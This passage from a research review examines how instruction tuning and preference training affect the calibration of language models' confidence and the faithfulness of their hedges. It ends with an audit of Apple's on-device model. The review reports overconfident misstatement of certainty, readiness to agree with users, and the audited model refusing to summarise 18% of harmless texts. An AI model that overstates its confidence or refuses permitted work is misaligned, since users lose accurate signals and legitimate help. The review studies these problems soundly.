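2. the tuned model with the same plain text;
3. the tuned model with the question in its chat format.

Conditions 1 and 2 differ only in training, and conditions 2 and 3 differ only in the prompt. The questions came from MMLU, and the confidence score for each option was the probability the model assigned to its letter.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format |
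|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .066 | .118 | .167 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .057 | .080 | .109 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | .043 | .240 | .242 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | .040 | .113 | .137 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | .062 | .384 | .421 | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | .103 | .223 | .245 | 73% | 74% |

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. On average, the training raised ECE by .131 and the chat format raised it by another .027, but for Llama 3.1 8B the two contributed about equally to the increase.

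The smaller differences may be due to chance. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the experiment are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests it used only about 285 questions. The average effect of the training is too large to be due to chance, but the effect of the format is less certain.

These ECEs cover all four options for every question, not just the one the model would choose. A model that gave each option a probability of .25 would have an ECE of zero, so these figures aren't comparable with ECEs for chosen answers alone.

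Base models were also generally better calibrated than their tuned versions on the medical questions in *SupportCal* (2026). *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for free-form answers to TriviaQA in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo2 families.

They also had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B score the tuned version's answers, which reduced the ECE of token confidence from .173 to .031 and its Brier score from .209 to .172. Rescaling the tuned model's own probabilities with a temperature fitted on graded answers worked about as well, with an ECE of .023 and a Brier score of .170. This suggests that on TriviaQA the tuned model's probabilities mostly needed a different scale, and still contained about as much information as the base model's about which answers were right.

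### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly how confident they were in an answer. They presented each of the four options in turn, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The next table shows averages over the six models.

| Method | Extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's | ECE, base model | ECE, shown as the model's answer | ECE, shown as the user's answer |
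|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | .158 | .096 | .288 | .190 |
| Stated percentage | .181 | .393 | .608 | .429 |
| Stated phrase | .268 | .340 | .501 | .240 |

Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Tuned models often agree too readily with their users, which would have the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident. Part of the difference may come from the prompts' wording, since they asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

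The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2 on MMLU, where the model was more confident in its own answers by .076 for P(True), .112 for percentages and .222 for phrases. On TruthfulQA, the six open models were .080 to .109 more confident in their own answers on average, depending on the method. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered their ECE on TruthfulQA by .063 to .080.

This change to the prompt is easy to make, but the MMLU results may overstate its usefulness. The models were far too confident to begin with, and three of the four options are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers a model's confidence will improve ECE. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

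The experiment includes no ranking measure such as AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the change helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A product team could find out by asking about the answers its model actually gives, in both forms, and comparing the AUROCs.

### Why the results for stated confidence conflict

Tao and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that post-training improved both calibration and discrimination for all three of their confidence scores. As part of a study of 80 models on MMLU-Pro, they compared six pairs of base and tuned Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The averages of their detailed results for these pairs support only part of their conclusion.

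| Score | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Pairs in which ECE improved | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | .356 | .410 | 0 of 6 | .571 | .641 |
| Stated number | .445 | .397 | 6 of 6 | .601 | .658 |
| Hedges rated by a judge model | .307 | .302 | 4 of 6 | .742 | .748 |

Token confidence had a worse ECE after tuning in every pair, as it did on MMLU, but its AUROC improved in five of the six pairs. This again suggests that tuning damaged the scale of the probabilities more than their ranking of answers.

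The real disagreement is about the confidence numbers that models state. On MMLU, the ECE of these numbers rose in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, including two sizes of Qwen3 that Tao and colleagues also tested. The mean confidence in each experiment helps explain why. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its ECE plus the share of rated answers that are right, which is .25 when the model rates all four options.

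| Model | Every option on MMLU, base | Every option on MMLU, tuned | Chosen answer on MMLU-Pro, base | Chosen answer on MMLU-Pro, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | .70 | .90 | .93 | .90 |
| Qwen3 30B | .65 | .93 | .93 | .93 |

By this estimate, the tuned models stated a confidence of about .90 to .93 in both experiments, and only the base models' stated confidence differed between experiments. One possible reason is that the base models gave lower confidence to options they would not have chosen, while the tuned models gave high confidence to any answer presented as their own.

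The prompts may also have contributed. Tao and colleagues asked for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence number in one reply, and told the model to hedge if it was unsure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for the number separately and chose the most probable percentage after correcting each percentage's probability for how likely the model was to write it without seeing the question. No experiment has varied these details one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

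In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, asking only about the option each model favored. Their results show that the effect of tuning on calibration depends heavily on the base model's starting point. After tuning, the ECE of token confidence rose in all nine settings. Stated confidence also rose on average in all nine, but its ECE fell in six.

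Instruction tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B's calibration on easy science questions but worsened it on MMLU. On the science questions, the base model's stated confidence averaged 49%, although it was right 82% of the time. Tuning raised its confidence to 90% and left accuracy unchanged, so ECE fell from .330 to .085. On MMLU, tuning raised confidence by a similar amount, from 48% to 92%, but accuracy only from 64% to 68%. The model went from underconfident to overconfident, and ECE rose from .166 to .237.

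Even the pattern for token probabilities has exceptions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of models, before and after tuning, on recognizing what a user wants. Calibration worsened after tuning in five pairs and improved in three. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three, ECE fell from .173 to .066. The confidence scores were approximations based on free text, so this is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results.

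Many recent models have also been trained to reason step by step, which can reduce ECE simply by making answers more accurate. When Tao and colleagues switched on reasoning in the tuned Qwen3-4B, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from .370 to .165. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, which more than accounts for the drop in ECE, and the model's stated confidence did not fall.

### Languages outside the tuning data

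Tuning in one language can make a model overconfident in others. Huang, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on example replies, mostly in widely used languages, and tested them on a version of MMLU in 42 languages (*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, 2026). After training on one such dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose only from 43.1% to 44.0%, while its ECE rose from .023 to .073. Gemma 2 2B's ECE rose from .051 to .317 after training on another.

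In Yoruba, which did not appear in the tuning data, confidence increased but accuracy did not. A product that looks well calibrated in English could therefore be overconfident in other languages, so each language needs its own test.

Instruction tuning does not always worsen calibration. On a harder test in 29 languages, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from .150 to about .13 after tuning, possibly because its accuracy rose by 4 to 7 percentage points.

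These models had only supervised fine-tuning, so human preferences cannot be the sole cause of overconfidence. Supervised fine-tuning uses a proper scoring rule, which should reward honest probabilities, but the rule applies only to the tuning examples. A model can learn suitable probabilities for those and still be overconfident on exam questions in Yoruba.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found less damage from supervised fine-tuning. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO, which does not use a proper scoring rule. In the Olmo2-7B checkpoints that Tan and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, the ECE of token confidence rose from .163 after supervised fine-tuning to .196 after DPO and .212 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, while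 the ECE of stated confidence improved from .300 to .227 to .205. Preference training seems to further worsen the calibration of token confidence, but how much depends on the model and the data.

### Reward models that prefer confident text

One proposed cause of overconfidence is that reward models give higher scores to replies that express more confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) tested this by adding either a high or a low confidence score to the same reply. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when the benchmark listed the reply as the worse of a pair. A model trained with such a reward model would learn to state high confidence whether or not it was right.

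*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score different wordings. The average reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added emphasis, and −1.86 for hedged statements. Training a model on these rewards would therefore discourage both hedges and emphatic words like "definitely". The reward model may have learned to penalize hedging from human raters, who also tend to dislike it.

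These preferences plausibly explain why tuned models give such high confidence numbers and hedge so little. They are a poor explanation for changes in token confidence on multiple-choice questions, because an option's letter contains no confident or doubtful wording for a reward model to score. They also can't explain overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning alone, which uses no reward model.

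### Probability concentrated on preferred answers

A second explanation, preference collapse, does apply to token confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2025) with the idea that training on human preferences moves probability toward the preferred answer and away from alternatives that might be correct.

The usual mathematics of RLHF shows how this can happen. Training raises the reward $r(y)$ of the model's answers, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original probabilities $\pi_0(y)$. The ideal solution is

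$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of .60 and another .40, and the reward for the more likely answer is higher by 1. Tuning with $\beta = .5$ raises the odds in that answer's favor from 1.5 to $1.5\,e^{2}$, or about 11, and its probability to .92. The model chooses the same answer as before, and that answer is still right 60% of the time, so the model's confidence is now 32 points too high.

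This also suggests when rescaling can undo training's effect on confidence. If the rewards happen to increase in proportion to the answers' original log-probabilities, training has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and raising it again restores the original values. That would fit the early result with a temperature of 2.5. If the rewards depend on something else, such as tone, no single temperature can undo the change.

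There is good evidence that models concentrate their probability on fewer answer options after instruction tuning. Proskurina and colleagues scored how evenly each model spread its probability over the options, from 0 (all on one) to 1 (equal shares). For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, this score fell from .430 to .131 after tuning, while accuracy stayed at 72% and the ECE of token confidence rose from .044 to .213. But the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show that training on human preferences caused the change.

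### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

A third explanation concerns the benchmarks developers try to do well on. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that training leads models to predict an answer, even a wrong one, rather than identify questions they can't answer. A benchmark that counts only correct answers encourages this because it scores abstaining the same as being wrong.

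Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $t$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - t\,(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{t}{1+t}.$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the expected gain of 0.75 points equals the expected loss of 3 × 0.25. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

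The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. One model guesses on those 40 and the other abstains.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

A developer who selects models by accuracy alone would pick the one that guesses. TruthfulQA's original truthfulness score has the opposite flaw, because it rewards abstaining.

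This argument explains why a model would answer when it is unsure, but not why it would be overconfident. A model could guess on every question and honestly report 25% confidence each time without changing its score on an accuracy benchmark. The calculation also doesn't show how strongly benchmarks influence real training. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers, then compare how often each version abstains and how well calibrated it is.

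The three explanations are compatible. One concerns how confidently a model writes, another how it distributes its probability, and the third whether it answers at all. None of the experiments here measures how much each contributes to a finished model's overconfidence.

### Accuracy information inside the model

A model may state too much confidence even though its activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such an estimate in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model was right, then trained a probe to predict that accuracy from the model's activations before it began to answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

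In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below .04 in every layer.

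In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. To check for a connection that single directions would miss, Miao and Ungar found ten directions related to accuracy and ten related to stated confidence. The two groups were almost as far apart as random groups. After they removed the confidence directions from the activations, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its predictive power.

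The relationship depends on the prompt. With another way of calculating the directions, their similarity reached .26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and fell to −.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. Miao and Ungar attribute the drop to interference from reasoning. But the model had to give its rating before the solution, and they read the activations before it wrote anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the drop.

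They then tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model states. They used eleven prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence and, for each question, subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence. Steering, which means adding a multiple of the resulting vector during generation, moved the base Llama 3.1 8B's mean stated confidence on TruthfulQA from 52% down to 39% or up to 86%. Vectors taken from base models also worked in the tuned versions. In the tuned Llama, the strongest negative steering lowered mean stated confidence from 88% to 11%.

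Finally, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question. On mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell from .149 to .037 for Llama, from .351 to .033 for Mistral and from .360 to .107 for Qwen2.5. They averaged 50 confidence ratings for each question and compared the average with accuracy over 50 answers, so these figures measure calibration across questions, not for individual answers.

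The steering results show that stated confidence can change without new information about the question, so it is a poor guide to what the activations contain. They don't show that the model was aware of its likely accuracy and concealed it, because the accuracy probe was trained on graded answers and a probe can find information that the model never uses. In the last experiment, the improvement came from that probe. Steering only made the model state something close to the probe's estimate, which a product could show directly.

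The results also don't show that instruction tuning suppressed the model's uncertainty. The detailed measurements of the two directions come from a base model, so the separation existed before any tuning. The experiments in *BaseCal* are more direct evidence of what tuning changes. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from a tuned model's final activations to those of its base model, without using correctness labels, and computed token confidence from the mapped activations. On TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from .173 to .039 for Llama 3.1 8B and from .212 to .031 for Olmo2-7B.

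Tuning therefore preserves much of the information behind the base models' better calibration. Recovering it helps only to the extent that the base model was well calibrated. On Natural Questions, Llama still had an ECE of .249 after the same map was applied, and using the base model itself gave .246.

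## Measuring the doubt a model puts into ordinary answers

Most of the experiments so far asked a model for a confidence score or computed one from its probabilities. Chat users rarely ask for or see such a score. They read a sentence such as "Timothy Findley wrote it" or "Timothy Findley probably wrote it", and a word like "probably" is the only sign of doubt. Asking for a percentage changes the prompt, so it doesn't test whether the model hedges when it should in an ordinary answer. A model may report 60% confidence when asked for a number but otherwise state the same answer without a hedge.

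A test can compare the doubt in a model's wording with whether the answer is true, as ordinary calibration does, or with the model's own uncertainty. A model whose wording matches its own uncertainty has faithful calibration.

### From an ordinary answer to a faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a way to score faithful calibration, and Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, adapted it to longer answers. The adapted procedure has five steps:

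1. Ask the question and save the answer.
2. Have a judge model list the claims in the answer. "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two.
3. Have the judge rate how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1.
4. Ask the same question 20 more times and have the judge check each new answer against each claim. The model's internal confidence in a claim is the share of new answers consistent with it, with unclear cases counted as half.
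5. Compare the decisiveness of each claim with the model's internal confidence in it.

For an answer with claims $A_1, \dots, A_N$,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{dec}$ is decisiveness and $\text{conf}$ is internal confidence. The best score is 1.

Yona and colleagues measure a model's internal confidence in a claim as 1 minus the fraction of sampled answers that contradict it. This is a form of sampling agreement, but it can be more lenient because only contradictions lower the score. If half the samples say "Hawaii" and half say "Honolulu, Hawaii", none contradicts another, so confidence is 1.

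Suppose 12 of the 20 new answers agree with a claim, so internal confidence is .60. If the model states the claim flatly, with a decisiveness of 1.0, the gap between decisiveness and confidence is .40 and faithfulness is .60. If it writes "probably", rated .7, the gap is .10 and faithfulness is .90. The next table adds two other phrases and a claim that 19 of the 20 answers agree with.

| Wording | Decisiveness | Faithfulness if 60% agree | Faithfulness if 95% agree |
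|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 1.0 | .60 | .95 |
| "Highly likely" | .9 | .70 | .95 |
| "Probably" | .7 | .90 | .75 |
| "About even" | .5 | .90 | .55 |

Hedging too much lowers the score as much as hedging too little. In a long answer, one badly hedged claim has little effect. If nine of ten claims match the model's confidence perfectly and the tenth is off by .50, the answer still scores .95, even if the tenth claim is the one the user needed.

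### Averaging within confidence bands

A plain average of faithfulness over many answers would mostly measure how sure the model usually is. If a model never hedges, the faithfulness of each claim equals the model's internal confidence in it, so a mean confidence of .95 would give a score of .95. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal bands of internal confidence, average faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands. A model that never hedges scores about .05 in the lowest band, .15 in the next and so on up to .95, which averages .50.

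Yona and colleagues treat .5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence. This is right for a model that always sounds certain, but other uninformative wording can do better. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, the banded score is about

$$\tfrac12 + d\,(1-d).$$

A model that wrote "probably" in every answer would score .71, and one that always wrote "about even" would score .75. Neither hedge would help a reader tell which answers the model was less confident in. A score above .5 therefore doesn't prove that a model hedges more when it is less confident, and researchers should also report how closely decisiveness follows confidence.

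The score also has a lower limit. If all ten bands contain answers, even the worst possible wording scores at least .20, so a lower score means that some bands were empty.

### Older models seldom hedged

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine deployed models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 MMLU questions in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of doubt or certainty. The multiple-choice format leaves little room for either, since a model can reply with a single letter. Prompts that asked for such expressions raised the share to 65%.

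Across all the prompts except the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% a doubtful one. On average, 47% of the answers marked as confident were wrong. The wording was still somewhat informative, because 68% of the answers marked as doubtful were wrong. Most of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty, so the 47% doesn't measure how often models are wrong when they use a confident phrase unprompted.

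Readers took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. In the experiment, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of each answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. This supports giving a plain statement a decisiveness of 1.0.

Human raters slightly disliked hedges, which may help explain why training favors confident text. In the preference data, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so the raters did not favor emphatic wording.

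Yona and colleagues found that models also rarely hedge in free-form answers. They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA and Natural Questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their banded scores were .52 to .57. Telling the models to hedge when unsure, sometimes with examples, raised the best scores on PopQA to .70 for Gemini Ultra and .63 for GPT-4. Even then, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence.

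### What prompting can change

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from .36 to .54. Choosing the best of five prompts for each dataset raised the range to .50–.62. The exact wording of the request mattered little overall, and no version was best for every model. Liu and colleagues then added 12 more elaborate strategies, including worked examples, personas and promises of a reward. None improved a model's average score by more than .08.

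The paper's own method, MetaFaith, uses a strong language model to write system prompts for the model under test. The prompts describe that model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can accurately sense how sure it is, and instruct it to match its wording to its confidence. The most effective version also lists 17 phrases with the average probability that survey respondents assigned to each. The table shows banded scores on PopQA with prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

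| Model | Simple request to hedge | With the phrase list | With the list and the metacognitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | .57 | .69 | .75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .60 | .66 | .73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .53 | .69 | .72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | .51 | .60 | .63 |

The phrase list alone accounts for roughly half to four-fifths of each gain, so a product team could get much of the benefit by telling a model what common hedges mean to people. Across all ten datasets, MetaFaith raised average scores by up to 0.24 over the simple request and left accuracy largely unchanged.

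A model could match the best score in the table, .75, by writing "about even" in every answer. The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from hedging the answers that need it and how much from hedging more in general.

Some evidence suggests the improvement is real. Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of response sets, and in 83% of cases preferred how the MetaFaith set communicated confidence. But all three worked with language models, and their preference doesn't show that the hedges helped them decide which answers to trust.

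### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

A model that uses hedges differently from people could still be informative if each hedge always went with the same level of internal confidence, because users could learn what the model means by "probably". In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this weaker requirement on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets, including TruthfulQA. They told the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence, so the results don't show how often models hedge unprompted.

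For each model and dataset, they averaged the internal confidence of all the sentences that contained a particular hedge. These are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B:

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | .58 | .66 | .88 | .96 |
| "Likely" | .57 | .63 | .88 | .96 |
| "Might" | .61 | .55 | .84 | .86 |
| "Possibly" | .50 | .50 | .84 | .86 |

Qwen3-32B's confidence varied more with the dataset than with the hedge it used. It was more confident when it wrote "possibly" on TruthfulQA than when it wrote "probably" on PopQA, so a user who asks about many subjects could not learn a fixed meaning for either word. The hedge was especially uninformative on TruthfulQA, where average confidence differed by only .04 between hedges.

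People usually read "probably" as about 70%. That is close to the model's average confidence on PopQA but far below its average on SciQ, where it hedged answers it almost always repeated.

### Whether newer models do better

Liu and Cohan measured how well a model's average confidence in sentences with a given hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge. In the next table, "error" is the average gap between the two. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the averages for different hedges, divided by their mean. The last two columns show how similarly a model ordered its hedges by confidence on different datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The first of these columns includes sentences without a hedge as their own category, and the second excludes them.

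| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread | Order, with unhedged sentences | Order, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .11 | .22 | .22 | .86 | .39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .09 | .13 | .08 | .76 | .03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .08 | .12 | .08 | .32 | .12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | .15 | .26 | .27 | .90 | .36 |
| GPT-5 | .11 | .26 | .16 | .83 | .33 |

Gemini 3 Flash has much lower error on other datasets than its predecessor, which makes it seem more consistent, but its confidence also varies less from hedge to hedge. If every hedge goes with nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, and the choice of hedge means little to a reader. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the confidence ranking of the model's hedges also had almost nothing in common across datasets. GPT-5 was no better than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano at keeping a hedge's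 meaning the same across datasets.

Newer models were therefore not clearly better at hedging, at least up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which have successors. Liu and Cohan switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum. Longer reasoning may give a model more information about its uncertainty before it answers, so current products could behave differently.

Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt without a phrase list on four of the models. The spread fell in all four, including from .22 to .15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from .29 to .13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Such a prompt can improve the faithfulness score while making hedges harder to tell apart, which is another reason to doubt that the score alone measures useful hedging.

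### Faithful answers can be false

Suppose a model says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and all 20 new answers agree. A flat assertion then has a faithfulness of 1, although the claim is false. If only half of the claims the model repeats this consistently are true, the calibrated wording would be "about even", which has a faithfulness of .50. Training the model to use that wording would improve its calibration but make it less faithful.

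Yona and colleagues use a similar case to argue for faithfulness. If a model has learned a falsehood from conspiracy forums and assigns it high confidence, a heavy hedge would misrepresent that confidence. They also point out that calibration requires a model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones. A model that can't do this would have to hedge everything equally, which would make the hedges useless. But a model can, in principle, always access its own uncertainty.

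These are good reasons to expect faithfulness from a model before expecting calibration. But someone with a medical question needs to know whether the answer is right, and a faithful model will state a misconception without hedging if it always repeats it. Researchers using TruthfulQA should therefore measure both faithfulness and calibration. The same limit applies to remedies such as the one proposed in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to hedge in line with the variation in their answers but leaves the answers unchanged.

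It is less clear how often the two goals conflict in practice. Liu and colleagues report that two methods designed for factual calibration reduced faithfulness in four models on four datasets. Faithfulness scores were .51 to .62 with a simple request to hedge. They fell to .17 to .29 with FaR, a prompt that has the model list facts and reflect on them, and to .10 to .17 with SAR, which estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the most relevant tokens.

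The SAR result is weak evidence of a conflict. SAR estimates uncertainty but doesn't rewrite answers. Its scores are also all below .20, the lowest score possible when every band contains answers. The drop probably reflects a change in the confidence scores used for the comparison, not worse hedging. Temperature scaling, the third method tested, left faithfulness the same or higher in 11 of 16 cases.

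Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the same hedge can be both faithful and calibrated when sampling agreement follows accuracy. In 7 of their 13 models, the internal confidence behind a hedge tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with an average correlation above .6. Sampling agreement is least likely to follow accuracy on misconceptions.

### How well a judge model reads hedges

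All these scores depend on the judge model's ratings of decisiveness. For common phrases, its average ratings are close to people's. Liu and Cohan had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 110 sentences for each of 16 hedges, and compared the results with a survey of how people interpret the same hedges.

| Phrase | Median in the survey | Middle half of responses | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | .95 | .90 to .98 | .93 |
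| "We believe" | .75 | .65 to .85 | .75 |
| "Probably" | .70 | .60 to .75 | .68 |
| "About even" | .50 | .50 to .50 | .55 |
| "Probably not" | .25 | .15 to .30 | .33 |
| "Improbable" | .10 | .05 to .22 | .12 |

Part of this agreement is built in. The judge's instructions include example ratings, such as .689 for a sentence with "probably", which is almost exactly the survey's average for that word. MetaFaith takes its phrase list from the same survey, so it gives the model under test the scale that the judge uses. This would be a serious flaw if the scale were arbitrary, but it is less serious here because the scale reflects what people understand these words to mean.

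The judge does less well on ordinary prose. On 800 texts of different lengths and subjects, its ratings correlated with people's at .68, so they explain a little under half of the variation. Newer judges are not necessarily better, since GPT-5 reached only .55 and Gemini 3 Flash .62. The instructions also matter. When Liu and colleagues tried the original 2024 rating setup on 300 hedged answers, its ratings correlated with the survey at .21, compared with .67 for their own setup, which makes the earlier faithfulness scores less reliable.

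Even a perfect judge could only predict how an average reader would interpret a hedge. A quarter of the people in the survey took "we believe" to mean a probability of .65 or less, and another quarter took it to mean .85 or more. So the same hedge can convey a model's confidence accurately to one reader and mislead another. Interpretations may differ even more among people in other countries or speaking other languages.

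Some errors come from counting words as hedges when they may not express doubt. In one example, Liu and Cohan treat "often" as a hedge in GPT-5's statement that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae, but the word describes how frequently something happens, not how sure the model is. The "may" in "You may get arthritis" is ambiguous because it could mean either that the person is at risk or that the model doubts the claim.

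Abstentions cause a different error. When asked who wrote *The New Troy*, GPT-4o mini replied that the authorship was uncertain, and its 20 other answers were similar. Liu and colleagues list this as a mismatch, with a decisiveness of .35 and an internal confidence of 1.0. But the model had consistently abstained, which is what a user would want. Their rules exclude abstentions from the banded score, but the judge had treated this one as a claim. Researchers can catch such cases by having people check a sample of the extracted claims as well as the ratings.

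## Testing confidence in deployed products

A benchmark result comes from one prompt, one mix of questions and usually one reply to each question. A product with many users differs in all three, and any of these differences can make a confidence score unreliable even if it was reliable in testing.

| | Benchmark | Product with many users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One fixed text | A system prompt that the developer revises, followed by whatever users write |
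| Topics | A fixed mix | A mix that changes with the users |
| Error rate | Known, because every answer has a grade | Usually unknown, and different for each topic |
| Length | Usually one question and one answer | Conversations in which users object, agree or ask again |
| Reader | A script that reads scores | A person who reads words |

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation, for example to set the tone of a customer service assistant.

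### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Apple builds a language model with about 3 billion parameters into its devices and lets outside developers use it in their apps. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the version developers get. Apple's published results describe a more specialised version that developers can't use. A model like this typically runs without a server checking its answers before the user reads them.

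For the audit, Pandey and colleagues sent the same questions to Apple's model and three open models of similar size. About 2,900 were factual questions from TriviaQA and a multilingual version of MMLU. Another 110 had a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist. The models also had to summarise 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news articles. The researchers called an answer confident if the model gave it a confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

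| Measure | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | .47 | .47 | .52 | .50 |
| ECE of stated confidence | .70 | .65 | .54 | .57 |
| Factual answers that were confident and wrong | 68% | 66% | 36% | 54% |
| False premises that got a confident answer | 69% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Harmless texts the model refused to summarise | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

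On the factual questions, Apple's model had a mean stated confidence of 98.8 and an AUROC of .471 (95% interval .456 to .485). Right answers tended to rank slightly below wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could usefully separate the two. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC only to .529.

The ECE adds little to this, because when nearly every score is close to 100, ECE is roughly the share of wrong answers. The figures imply that the model answered about 29% of the questions correctly. The grader required an exact match after minor clean-up, so the ECEs and the shares of confident errors are probably too high, and the AUROCs may be too close to .5.

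Stated confidence was no better at ranking answers in the other three models than in Apple's, but Apple's model differed much more from them on questions with false premises. It challenged the premise or declined to answer only 31% of the time, and it refused 0.7% of 150 ordinary control questions. Ministral also had an AUROC at chance, but it confidently answered only 7% of the false-premise questions. A test of confidence on ordinary questions would have missed this difference, so product tests should include false premises separately. The other models ran on a hosted service instead of a device, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 percentage points.

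Users also had few clues in the text that an answer was wrong. In 3,019 confident short answers from Apple's model, Pandey and colleagues measured 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedges and the stated confidence. A classifier that used all 15 to separate right answers from wrong ones had an AUROC of .55. They conclude that the model's errors are harder to detect than any other model's, but the figure for Gemma was slightly lower, at .54. The classifier did not use any knowledge of the subjects, so a reader who knows something about the topic could do better.

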